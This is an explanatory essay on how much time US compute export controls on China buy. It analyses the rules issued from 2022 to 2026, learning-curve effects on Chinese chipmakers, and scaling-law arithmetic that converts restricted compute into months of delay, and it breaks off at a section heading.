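# How much time compute restrictions buy in a fast technology race, and whether temporary ones are worth their cost

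## What a compute restriction is and what it means to buy time

A compute restriction is a rule by which one state limits a rival's access to compute, the computing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The rule can cover specialised chips, the equipment needed to make them, or the rental of chips in someone else's data centre. The main case today is the set of export controls on China that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2022 and has since revised.

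China has chip designers, chip factories and strong AI laboratories of its own, so the controls are unlikely to keep it away from advanced AI for good. They might gain time, meaning some months or years in which the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given date) stays in American hands. This time is hard to measure because it is easy to confuse how far China is behind with how far the controls have held it back.

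### The supply chain and where a rule can act on it

AI chips are the product of a long chain of companies, starting with those that make chipmaking equipment. One of these, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Foundries buy chipmaking equipment and use it to make chips that other companies design. The largest foundry company is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's leading one is SMIC. The designers include Nvidia and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. Other manufacturers mount the finished chips in servers, data-centre operators install the servers by the thousand, and AI developers own the data centres or rent time in them.

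Much of this happens outside the United States. US law covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Commerce Department reviews exporters' licence applications under a stated policy. An application will normally fail under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

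A rule on chipmaking equipment takes years to cause a chip shortage, because the rival's foundries keep the machines they have and a new factory would have taken years to build and tune anyway. The shortage is also hard to end, since the rival must learn to build the machines itself. A rule on chips works sooner, though the rival keeps the chips it already owns and may have stockpiled more before the rule began. The rule's effect grows as better chips come out that the rival cannot buy. Stopping a foreign foundry from serving Chinese chip designers works faster than a rule on equipment but slower than a rule on chips, because supply continues until the orders already in production run out.

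Restrictions on rented compute take effect fastest, because a developer that rents has no stock of chips to fall back on. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on large-scale renting by Chinese companies on 16 November 2026. Nine days later, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* that Tencent's president had warned that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and that Alibaba's chief executive had said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and an analyst at Maybank counted at least two of Nvidia's server partners that had suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. These reports are good evidence that the rule quickly disrupted companies' plans, but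 they don't yet show that any model has arrived late. A rule on renting is probably also the quickest to undo, since the chips still exist and the operator can restore the customer's access.

### Why training and running a model both take compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, the developer feeds in text in small pieces (tokens), measures how wrong the predictions are, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this across the whole body of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H200, an important chip in the current rules, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and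 perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand H200s would finish this training run in about 17 days.

Running the finished model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. For the same model, a reply of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is less than a second's work for one chip. But millions of people asking questions, or software agents working on tasks for hours, can use more compute in total than training did. The chip also has to fetch parameters from memory again for each new token, so speed is often limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) rather than by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

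Training a model and running it overlap. In reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens the behavior that worked. Each attempt requires running the model. Developers also run many small experiments before they commit to a large training run.

A developer that is short of compute has some choice about what to cut. It can protect its main training run by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. A restriction could therefore do real damage to a rival's AI industry while barely delaying the release of its best model. The damage may also be uneven. A Maybank analyst interviewed by Kok and colleagues expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best because they invested early in data centres at home, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from competitors.

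### Lag, delay and compute gap

Suppose American developers reach some level of capability in January and Chinese developers reach it in August. The lag, the time by which one side's best model trails the other's, is seven months, and anyone can observe it given an agreed test of capability. The delay is how much later the Chinese developers reached that level than they would have without the restriction. It can't be observed, because it depends on what would have happened without the restriction.

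If the Chinese developers would have been seven months behind anyway, because of weaker methods or less money, the restriction delayed them by nothing. If they would have drawn level in January, it delayed them by seven months. If they would have got there the previous October, three months ahead of the Americans, the delay is ten months. Write L for the date on which the leader reaches the capability, R for the date on which the rival does, and R₀ for the date on which the rival would have done so without the restriction. Then:

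lag = R − L

delay = R − R₀ = lag − (R₀ − L)

The term in brackets is the lag that would have existed without the restriction, and estimating it is nearly all of the difficulty. It could be larger than the observed lag, in which case the delay would be negative. The restriction would then have sped the rival up, for example by pushing its engineers towards more efficient methods.

Changes in the lag over time are a limited guide to a restriction's effect, because a rival that is catching up for other reasons will show a shrinking lag even if the restriction is slowing it down. A restriction can also delay the leader, since lost sales may leave American chip companies with less to spend on research. If it sets the rival back by six months and the leader by two, the lead grows by only four months. The delay may also differ between capabilities, and is probably longest for those that need the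 most compute.

The compute gap is a third quantity, the ratio of one side's available compute to the other's. It measures an input, so converting it into months requires assumptions about how fast compute grows and how far better algorithms can substitute for it. The ratio also depends on which compute is counted. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located. By that definition, restricting Chinese firms' ability to rent compute widens the gap even if no chips move. In Rhodium's strict enforcement scenario, which also assumes less smuggling and an end to H200 licences, the 2027 gap doubles from 6 to 12.

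Quantity matters for a further reason, which economists describe with two terms. A scale effect is a gain in performance or cost that comes from using or producing more at once. A foundry that runs at full capacity spreads the price of its machines over more chips, and a developer with one large cluster can finish a training run that would tie up a small cluster for years. A learning curve is the fall in unit cost, or the rise in yield (the share of chips that work), as cumulative production grows. Its usual form is

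c(n) = c(1) × n⁻ᵇ

where c(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b sets how steep the curve is. With b = 0.32, every doubling of all the units made so far cuts the unit cost by a fifth. A producer loses a scale effect when its output falls and regains it when output recovers, whereas most of what it has learned stays with it. The same restriction can thus take scale away from Chinese AI developers, who have fewer chips to work with, and hand experience to Chinese chipmakers, who gain the customers that Nvidia loses.

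### The American rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link-speed test and began using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. It also added a test of performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, so it is much better suited to running models than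 to training them.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce published the broadest of the rules, the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide, tiered system of licences for advanced chips and added controls on the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it eighteen months later, noting that it had never been enforced. Policy on the H20 chip reversed even faster. The administration halted sales to China in April 2025 and, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, told Nvidia three months later that they could resume.

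A larger easing came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies for case-by-case review, but Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not.

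The conditions are strict as written. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers. The buyer must screen its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. On a plain reading, this cap stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips.

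The fee is an import duty and does not appear in this rule. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) traces it to a presidential proclamation of 14 January. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, so the chips must enter the country, pay the duty and leave again. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

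The rule of November 2026 went the other way. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent them in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to close that route. ("Super intelligence" here means AI; an executive order changed the term in federal documents.) The rule still controls the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million in one data centre or several linked ones. That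 is about 760 H200s, which would take seven and a half months to complete the training run that 10,000 of them could finish in 17 days.

Above the threshold, Commerce will review licence applications case by case. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that operate there. It also leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

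In early December 2026, both of that year's rules are in force, along with the older controls on equipment and on stronger chips. But China does not receive all the chips that the law permits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Some of the present shortage is therefore China's own choice, and an estimate that attributes all of it to the American rules will overstate their effect.

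Congress may soon add to these controls. On 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills but had not yet become law, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department already has a presumption of denying licences for such chips, so the bill would mainly stop the executive branch from reversing its policy, as it did with the H20 and the H200. The bill is also unusual in specifying a period, although 18 months is only a minimum.

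### What the argument is about

Whether such a restriction is a good idea depends on three questions. How long is the delay? Does it last, or does it fade as the rival makes more of the restricted input itself (self-supply) and the leader's methods spread? Is the time gained worth the lost sales, the retaliation and a stronger Chinese chip industry?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among those who want tighter controls while the American lead is large. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of tighter controls argue that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, may be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can risk pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than it could, only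 if China slows down as well.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is among those who would rather keep China dependent on American chips. He argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department made a similar argument in January, when its official in charge of export controls said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that licensed H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

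Others think that a lead matters less than how widely a country's companies, armed forces and public services use AI. If they are right, a few months at the frontier are worth little, and a shortage of chips for running models may matter more than a delay in getting new ones.

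## Learning-curve theory and the market a restriction protects

For Chinese chipmakers, an American refusal to sell AI chips to China has much the same effect as a Chinese ban on imports, a traditional way to shelter a young industry until it can compete. The economic case for such shelter is usually that companies get better at producing as they produce more, so a protected market now can create a strong competitor later. Learning-curve theory helps to work out how much an American restriction promotes Chinese self-supply, and under what conditions.

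### How experience lowers cost

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an airframe fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists now call this Wright's law. It is the learning curve from the previous section, C(Q) = C₁ × Q⁻ᵇ, where Q is cumulative output. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the learning rate (the percentage fall per doubling) is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, which is about 10% when b is 0.15 and 20% when b is 0.32. At a steady rate of production, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so experience lowers costs fastest early on.

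Much of the learning in chipmaking raises yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that up to 90% of a new chip's early output can be defective, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. A foundry pays to process a whole wafer, the silicon disc that holds many chips, whether or not the chips work. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% therefore cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. At a learning rate of 20%, that reduction takes almost ten doublings of cumulative output, or roughly a 900-fold increase. Yield can't exceed 100%, so the curve for any one product eventually flattens.

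Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that chipmakers learned through deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not through volume alone. Some of the knowledge applied only to the plant where engineers had developed the process, and companies lost it when they moved the process elsewhere. So new customers give a Chinese foundry the money and the opportunity to learn, but its engineers still have to work out how to improve the process. A government willing to pay for trial production could buy some of the same experience without any American restriction.

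### From early volume to lasting advantage

*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models how an industry develops when each firm's costs depend on its accumulated volume. In the simplest case, a monopolist will sell 10 million chips over several years and values future money as much as present money. If it sells one extra chip this year, every later chip moves one place down the curve, so the extra chip adds only the cost of the ten-million-and-first, the cheapest of all. The firm should therefore set its price from the start as if its costs had already fallen to their final level. It may lose money on early sales as an investment in lower costs. *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese article by 李 on learning and competition, describes this pricing result of Spence's.

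If there is a rival, an early sale has a second benefit. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes an "advantage-building" motive, to move down one's own learning curve, from an "advantage-defending" motive, to keep the rival from moving down its curve. The second is close to Jensen Huang's case for selling to China. When Alibaba buys an H200, Huawei loses an order, and the foundry that makes Huawei's chips loses the practice. Such motives can change when firms produce. *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) showed that output rises over time when firms ignore their effect on one another, but can fall when they take it into account, because a firm then has a reason to produce heavily at the start.

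It is less clear that an early lead lasts. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two firms that compete on price for a sequence of buyers. They found that if the firms care either very little or a great deal about the future, the firm with more experience is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances improve as its lead grows. But they also constructed examples in which neither is true. A follower can have more to gain from the next sale than the leader does, because it still has most of its learning ahead of it, so it may cut its price further to win.

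A self-reinforcing lead can still be temporary. Besanko and colleagues point out that in Cabral and Riordan's basic model, both firms almost inevitably reach the bottom of the learning curve. Besanko and colleagues produce lasting dominance by adding forgetting to the model, so that a firm loses know-how when skilled staff leave or production lines stand idle. If forgetting is slow, both firms still reach the bottom, and if it is very fast, neither invests in learning. At rates in between, the leader defends its sales aggressively while the follower keeps losing the know-how it gains, and the industry can end up close to a monopoly. Dominance can also last because the follower leaves the market. When Cabral and Riordan added fixed costs and the possibility of exit, the leader had a reason to price low enough to drive its rival out.

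The effect of an American restriction on China's ability to supply its own chips depends on how Chinese chipmakers would have fared in open competition. They seem more likely to have survived and learned anyway, because Beijing supports them and has itself limited imports of the H200. In that case, the restriction only brings their progress forward. If they would instead have closed or stayed very small, it could give China an industry it would otherwise lack.

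### What chipmakers learn from one another

Experience also spreads between firms, through engineers who change jobs, shared suppliers and joint ventures. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a little diffusion raises output if firms ignore their rivals' reactions but lowers it if they act strategically. A plausible reason for the second result is that a strategic firm doesn't want its own production to help its competitors learn.

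Irwin and Klenow measured these spillovers in the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. They had quarterly data on 32 firms and seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992. They defined a firm's experience as, in simplified form,

E = own cumulative output + s × everyone else's cumulative output

and estimated s together with the learning rate. If s is 0, firms learn only from their own production, and if s is 1, they learn as much from a competitor's chip as from their own. The learning rate averaged about 20%, and s came out at about 0.3, so a firm learned over three times as much from a chip of its own as from someone else's. But the rest of the world usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so most of a firm's experience came from others. Learning crossed borders as easily as it moved within a country. Japanese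 firms, which many Americans at the time believed to be faster learners, were no different from the rest.

These estimates are indirect because Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Learning is also hard to separate from other improvements that come with time. When they added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for one generation fell from 18% to about 1% and for another from 16% to about 7%.

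More recently, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimated a similar learning rate, around 22%, for the kind of foundries that make AI processors, with strong spillovers across borders. It used some 17,000 survey responses from chip buyers between 2004 and 2019, excluding memory chips. The evidence for spillovers is that countries that adopted a technology late, including China, entered at lower prices than the pioneers, Taiwan and Japan, as if they had started partway down the curve. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule out that China subsidised the early stages of production, though other late entrants show the same pattern.

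The most important point in this work for a restriction is that companies can withhold spillovers. Goldberg and colleagues attribute spillovers to licensing, foreign investment, hiring across borders, and customers and suppliers who work with foundries in several countries. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think poorer access to that technology explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier of chipmaking, even though its policies were much like those of Taiwan and South Korea.

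Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese foundry makes 1 million chips a year, foreign foundries make 10 million, and s is 0.3. The Chinese foundry's experience then grows by 4 million chips a year, including 3 million from abroad. If a restriction doubles the foundry's own output but ends all contact with foreign firms, its experience grows by only 2 million a year, half the earlier rate. If foreign foundries made only 3 million chips a year, the two effects would roughly cancel out. A ban on chip sales alone wouldn't cut off foreign know-how, so the protective effect should be strongest when the leader stops selling chips but keeps supplying equipment, training and technical support.

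Researchers disagree about how long the experience stays useful. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped appreciably with the next in only two of seven cases. At one change of generation, seven firms entered the market and five left. They concluded that, with product cycles of three to five years, the gains from promoting a chip industry may be short-lived. Goldberg and colleagues, however, found that foundries carry experience over from one technology to another. Their study is probably the better guide for AI processors because it covers foundries and more recent technology. Irwin and Klenow's result may still matter for the stacks of DRAM beside those processors.

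### A worked example of protection and an equipment cap

The table shows the unit cost, as a percentage of its starting level, for a hypothetical Chinese foundry that has made 1 million AI chips so far, with a learning rate of 20% and no spillovers. Without a restriction, the foundry sells 1 million chips a year. With Nvidia shut out, it could sell 2 million. In the third case, a shortage of equipment holds it to half a million a year.

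| Chips made per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 88% | 74% | 64% |
| 1 million | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| 2 million | 70% | 53% | 44% |

At 1 million a year, cumulative output reaches 4 million after three years. That is two doublings, so cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its starting level. If protection raises output to 2 million a year, cumulative output reaches 7 million in the same three years and cost falls to about 53%. Without protection, the foundry would have taken six years to reach that cost.

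The cost saving is more modest than the gain in time. After three years the protected foundry's costs are about 16% lower than they would have been without protection. The difference can't exceed 20%, however long the foundry keeps making twice as many chips, because its cumulative output never quite reaches double what it would have been. If protection ends after three years and sales drop back to 1 million a year, the advantage shrinks to about 6% over the next decade. It would shrink less if the lower costs helped the foundry keep some of its new customers.

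This assumes that the foundry can double its output. If it has machines for only 1 million chips a year, extra orders lengthen the queue and raise prices, but the foundry stays in the middle row of the table. If equipment restrictions also stop it from replacing worn-out machines, it may drop to the top row and take six years to learn what it would have learned in three. Restrictions on equipment can therefore keep the foundry from gaining the experience that restrictions on chips would otherwise give it.

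A cap on machines is looser than a cap on chips, though. Better yields give more working chips from the same wafers, and a foundry can move machines from phone processors to AI processors. Higher prices help fund research. An equipment ban also creates a protected market for Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, who have a learning curve too.

A rough historical parallel is the 1986 trade agreement that the United States pressed Japan to accept, under which the Japanese government encouraged its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow found that, for two generations of memory chip already in full production, the agreement had the same effect as a rise of about 25% in Japanese producers' costs. For a third generation, which was just starting production, the equivalent rise was only about 6%. Limits on volume can therefore hurt chipmakers considerably, but these estimates don't measure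 how much learning the Japanese firms lost.

The equipment cap also matters for Chinese AI developers. Suppose that without restrictions they would have bought 1 million American chips a year along with 1 million Chinese ones. If the foundry can double its output at once, they still get 2 million chips, though perhaps worse ones, so the restriction delays them little and the foundry gains a lot of experience. If the foundry can't expand, they lose half their supply and the foundry gains no extra experience. Because the same additional chips relieve the shortage and give the foundry experience, a restriction is unlikely to cause a severe shortage and a large gain in experience at the same time. In practice a foundry takes several years to expand, so the shortage comes first and the gain in experience later.

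### Announcing that a restriction will end

So far the foundry has only filled the orders it received. But companies decide whether to build a plant or start a research programme based on what they expect to earn from it years later, which gives the leader another way to influence them. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) shows that a country can affect a rival's innovation today by committing to future trade policies.

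Their simplest model has two countries, Home and Foreign, whose people work either in production or in research. People in Foreign go into research if the value of the ideas they can expect to find at least matches their wage. The value of an idea is

v = Σ [β(1 − δ)]ˢ × mₛ × πₛ

summed over all future years s. Here πₛ is the profit the idea earns in year s, β is people's patience, δ is the yearly chance that the idea becomes obsolete, and mₛ is how much Foreign's consumers value a unit of money in year s compared with one today. Home can influence πₛ and mₛ by taxing its exports.

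If technology in both countries were fixed, Home's best export tax would be 1/(θπ), where π is the share of Foreign's spending that goes to its own goods and θ measures how similar producers are in productivity. Home has less power over a more self-sufficient rival, so the best tax falls as π rises. With Bai and colleagues' value of 2 for θ, the tax is 100% when Foreign supplies half of its own needs and about 63% when it supplies four-fifths.

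When technology can change, Home may also want to use the tax to reduce Foreign's research. It does in Bai and colleagues' example, where Home is still building up its technology. If Home can commit to future taxes, it sets the tax above the level it would choose if technology were fixed in the early years, and below that level later. Foreign's consumers then face high prices now and lower ones later, so they would rather spend later, and the interest rate rises. This makes future profits worth less today, so Foreign's people do less research and more of them work in production.

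But once the later years arrive, Foreign has already made its early research decisions, and Home would gain by breaking its promise and raising the tax again. Foreign can anticipate this, so a government that can't commit itself loses most of its influence over expectations. In the model, it subsidises its own research instead.

A ban on exports is roughly an infinitely high export tax, so the result suggests that a restriction discourages the target country from making its own supply more if it is severe now and will credibly ease later. The model works through prices and interest rates across a whole economy, but for chips, the profits a Chinese chipmaker expects probably matter more. A hypothetical plant costs $100 million, takes two years to build and then runs for ten. It earns $30 million a year while American chips are unavailable and $5 million a year once they return. At an interest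 rate of 10%, its earnings are worth about $152 million today if the restriction is permanent but only $44 million if it ends after three years. Investors will build the plant unless they think the restriction has at least about a 48% chance of ending on time.

Chinese companies have good reason to doubt an announced end date. If they believe it and hold back, the restriction will still be working when the date arrives, and Washington will be tempted to extend it. If they don't believe it, Washington loses little by lifting the restriction, but the companies will already have built their plants. American policy has also changed too often for investors to rely on any announced date. The 18-month minimum in the AI Overwatch Act would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a period of protection without setting a date for its end, which is the opposite of the policy the theory supports. A legal end date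 might be more believable than a promise, though Congress could renew the restriction.

Frequent reversals of the restrictions may discourage some investment, since a company that builds for a protected market could suddenly lose it. But they also give Chinese AI developers a reason to keep a domestic supplier as insurance, and this effect may well be stronger.

### Buyers, governments and the value of time

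These models leave little room for buyers who remember being cut off or plan ahead. Besanko and colleagues have a new buyer arrive in each period, and Goldberg and colleagues assume that buyers don't look ahead. Alibaba and Tencent can remember being cut off, and may keep buying Chinese chips after better American ones return. They have also written much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to Huawei's is a one-time expense. A temporary restriction could therefore affect self-supply for longer than the learning curve alone implies.

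The models also tend to leave out the rival's government. Bai and colleagues assume in their main analysis that Foreign doesn't respond. When they let it retaliate, Home sets lower tariffs, but the mechanism still operates. No government in their model wants self-sufficiency for its own sake. If Beijing would close its market even without American restrictions, those restrictions are less to blame for Chinese self-supply. But an American promise to resume sales would also do less to discourage self-supply, because Beijing can promise its chipmakers that the market will stay closed.

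*Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models countries that learn from what they import. Selling advanced goods to a rival can improve its technology, so a restriction can slow the rival's learning even as it protects the rival's producers. But the exporting country may want the rival to learn, because better foreign technology makes imports cheaper. In the version of the model fitted to data on the world economy, the best policy for the United States included lower export taxes to help other countries learn.

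That conclusion follows from Home's goal in these models, which is to maximize its own people's consumption. The models include no military competition and no benefit from being first to a particular AI capability. Someone who supports restrictions for security reasons can accept everything the models imply about chipmakers' incentives and still reject the policy recommendations drawn from them.

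The models also don't account for when the most important AI systems will arrive. If they arrive within a year or two, Chinese chipmakers will have had little time to use their extra experience. In the worked example, one year of doubled output lowers unit cost to 70% of its starting level instead of 80%. If those systems are ten years away, a short period of scarce chips may matter less than the chip industry that grew under the restriction's protection.

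## Scaling arithmetic that turns lost compute into months

While learning curves concern chipmakers, AI developers with less compute need longer to build a given model. A rough estimate of this delay requires the factor by which the restriction cuts the rival's compute and the rate at which the rival's compute and methods would otherwise improve.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from the compute that went into it. It usually measures quality by loss, the average error in the model's predictions of the next token, so a lower number is better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the form

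L(C) = A × C⁻ᵃ + L₀

where C is the number of operations in training, A is 1070, a is 0.155 and L₀ is 1.7. The last term is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H200s could finish in about 17 days, gives a loss of about 1.854. Half as many operations give 1.872. The removable part of the loss, everything above 1.7, rises by only 11%. To halve it, a developer would need nearly 90 times the compute.

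Small differences in loss can still go with large differences in what a model can do, and loss covers only part of how developers now build models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

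Effective compute accounts for better algorithms by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same loss with half the operations therefore doubles effective compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that each year the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, spending on the largest models grows 3.57-fold and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Together, these make effective compute grow about 14-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower estimate for physical compute, 4.1-fold a year, and 2.83-fold for algorithms, which together give about 12-fold.

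### The delay from a one-off loss of compute

Suppose the rival's effective compute would have been E₀ × Gᵗ after t years, where G is its yearly growth factor, and that a restriction divides it by R from the start. Some capability requires a fixed amount of effective compute. Under the restriction, the rival reaches that amount only once growth has made up for the missing factor of R, so

Gᵈ = R, and therefore d = ln R / ln G

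where d is the delay in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The constants in the scaling law do not appear. Any capability that depends only on effective compute arrives later by the same amount, however steep or shallow the law is.

The table shows the delay in months. The first row is based only on the growth of physical compute, so it applies if better algorithms cannot make up for missing chips.

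| Yearly growth (G) | Half the compute (R = 2) | A fifth (R = 5) | A tenth (R = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 5.9 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of R, even severe restrictions produce only limited delays. At 12-fold annual growth, each halving of the rival's compute adds 3.3 months. A two-year delay would require an R of 144, which means taking away more than 99% of the compute the rival would have had.

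The formula also implies that a given loss of compute buys less time when AI progress is faster. If G rises from 12 to 50, the delay from losing half the compute falls from 3.3 months to 2.1, because effective compute grows by about 39% a month instead of 23%. On any given day, the rival still has half the effective compute it would have had. The shorter delay is a problem for a government that wants time to pass a law or test safeguards, since such work takes months however fast AI moves. It matters less to a government that mainly wants better models than its rival has.

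R is easy to confuse with the compute gap, which compares the rival's compute with the leader's. R compares the rival's compute under the restriction with what it would have had otherwise. Putting the compute gap into the formula gives the rival's predicted lag, assuming that both sides have equally good methods. Rhodium Group forecasts that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6-fold to 12-fold. At 12-fold annual growth, that raises the predicted lag from 8.7 months to 12, so the stricter enforcement delays the rival by 3.3 months.

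Chip specifications are not a safe substitute for R either. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the recent easing of US rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Using these figures as R would imply that the easing shortened the delay from 15 months to 6. This holds only if Chinese developers buy the same number of chips under both sets of rules, but they can buy more of a weaker chip, and Beijing may not let them import all the stronger ones that Washington permits.

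### A restriction that slows growth

A sudden ban on renting compute causes something close to a one-off loss. Limits on chipmaking equipment, or a fixed ceiling on chip performance, act more by slowing the rival's growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 1.62-fold a year. If a rival has to keep buying the same old chip, but buys as many as it would have bought of the new ones, its yearly growth falls from 12-fold to about 7.4-fold.

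In a somewhat harsher case, the two sides start level, the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the restriction holds the rival's growth to 6-fold. After two years, the leader has 144 times its original effective compute and the rival has 36 times. The leader reached 36 times after 1.44 years, so the rival now matches what the leader had 6.7 months ago. But at 6-fold growth, the rival will need another 9.3 months to reach the leader's current level.

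Both figures describe the same fourfold gap. The leader crossed it at 12-fold a year, and the rival has to cross it at 6-fold a year:

looking back: ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years

looking ahead: ln 4 / ln 6 = 0.77 years

The two figures also concern different capabilities. The rival has just reached a capability that the leader reached 6.7 months ago, and it will need another 9.3 months to match the leader's current best. Comparing today's models gives only the first figure, so while a restriction is still widening the gap, the observed lag understates how long the rival needs to catch up to where the leader is now. If the rival would have kept level without the restriction, both figures also measure the delay the restriction causes.

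Both measures of the lag grow steadily while the growth rates differ, by 3.3 months a year looking back and 4.6 looking ahead. The forecast of 9.3 months assumes that the restriction continues. If it ended after two years and the rival's growth returned to 12-fold, the rival would need 6.7 months to reach the level the leader had when the restriction ended, though the leader would have advanced further by then.

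### Whether progress has sped up

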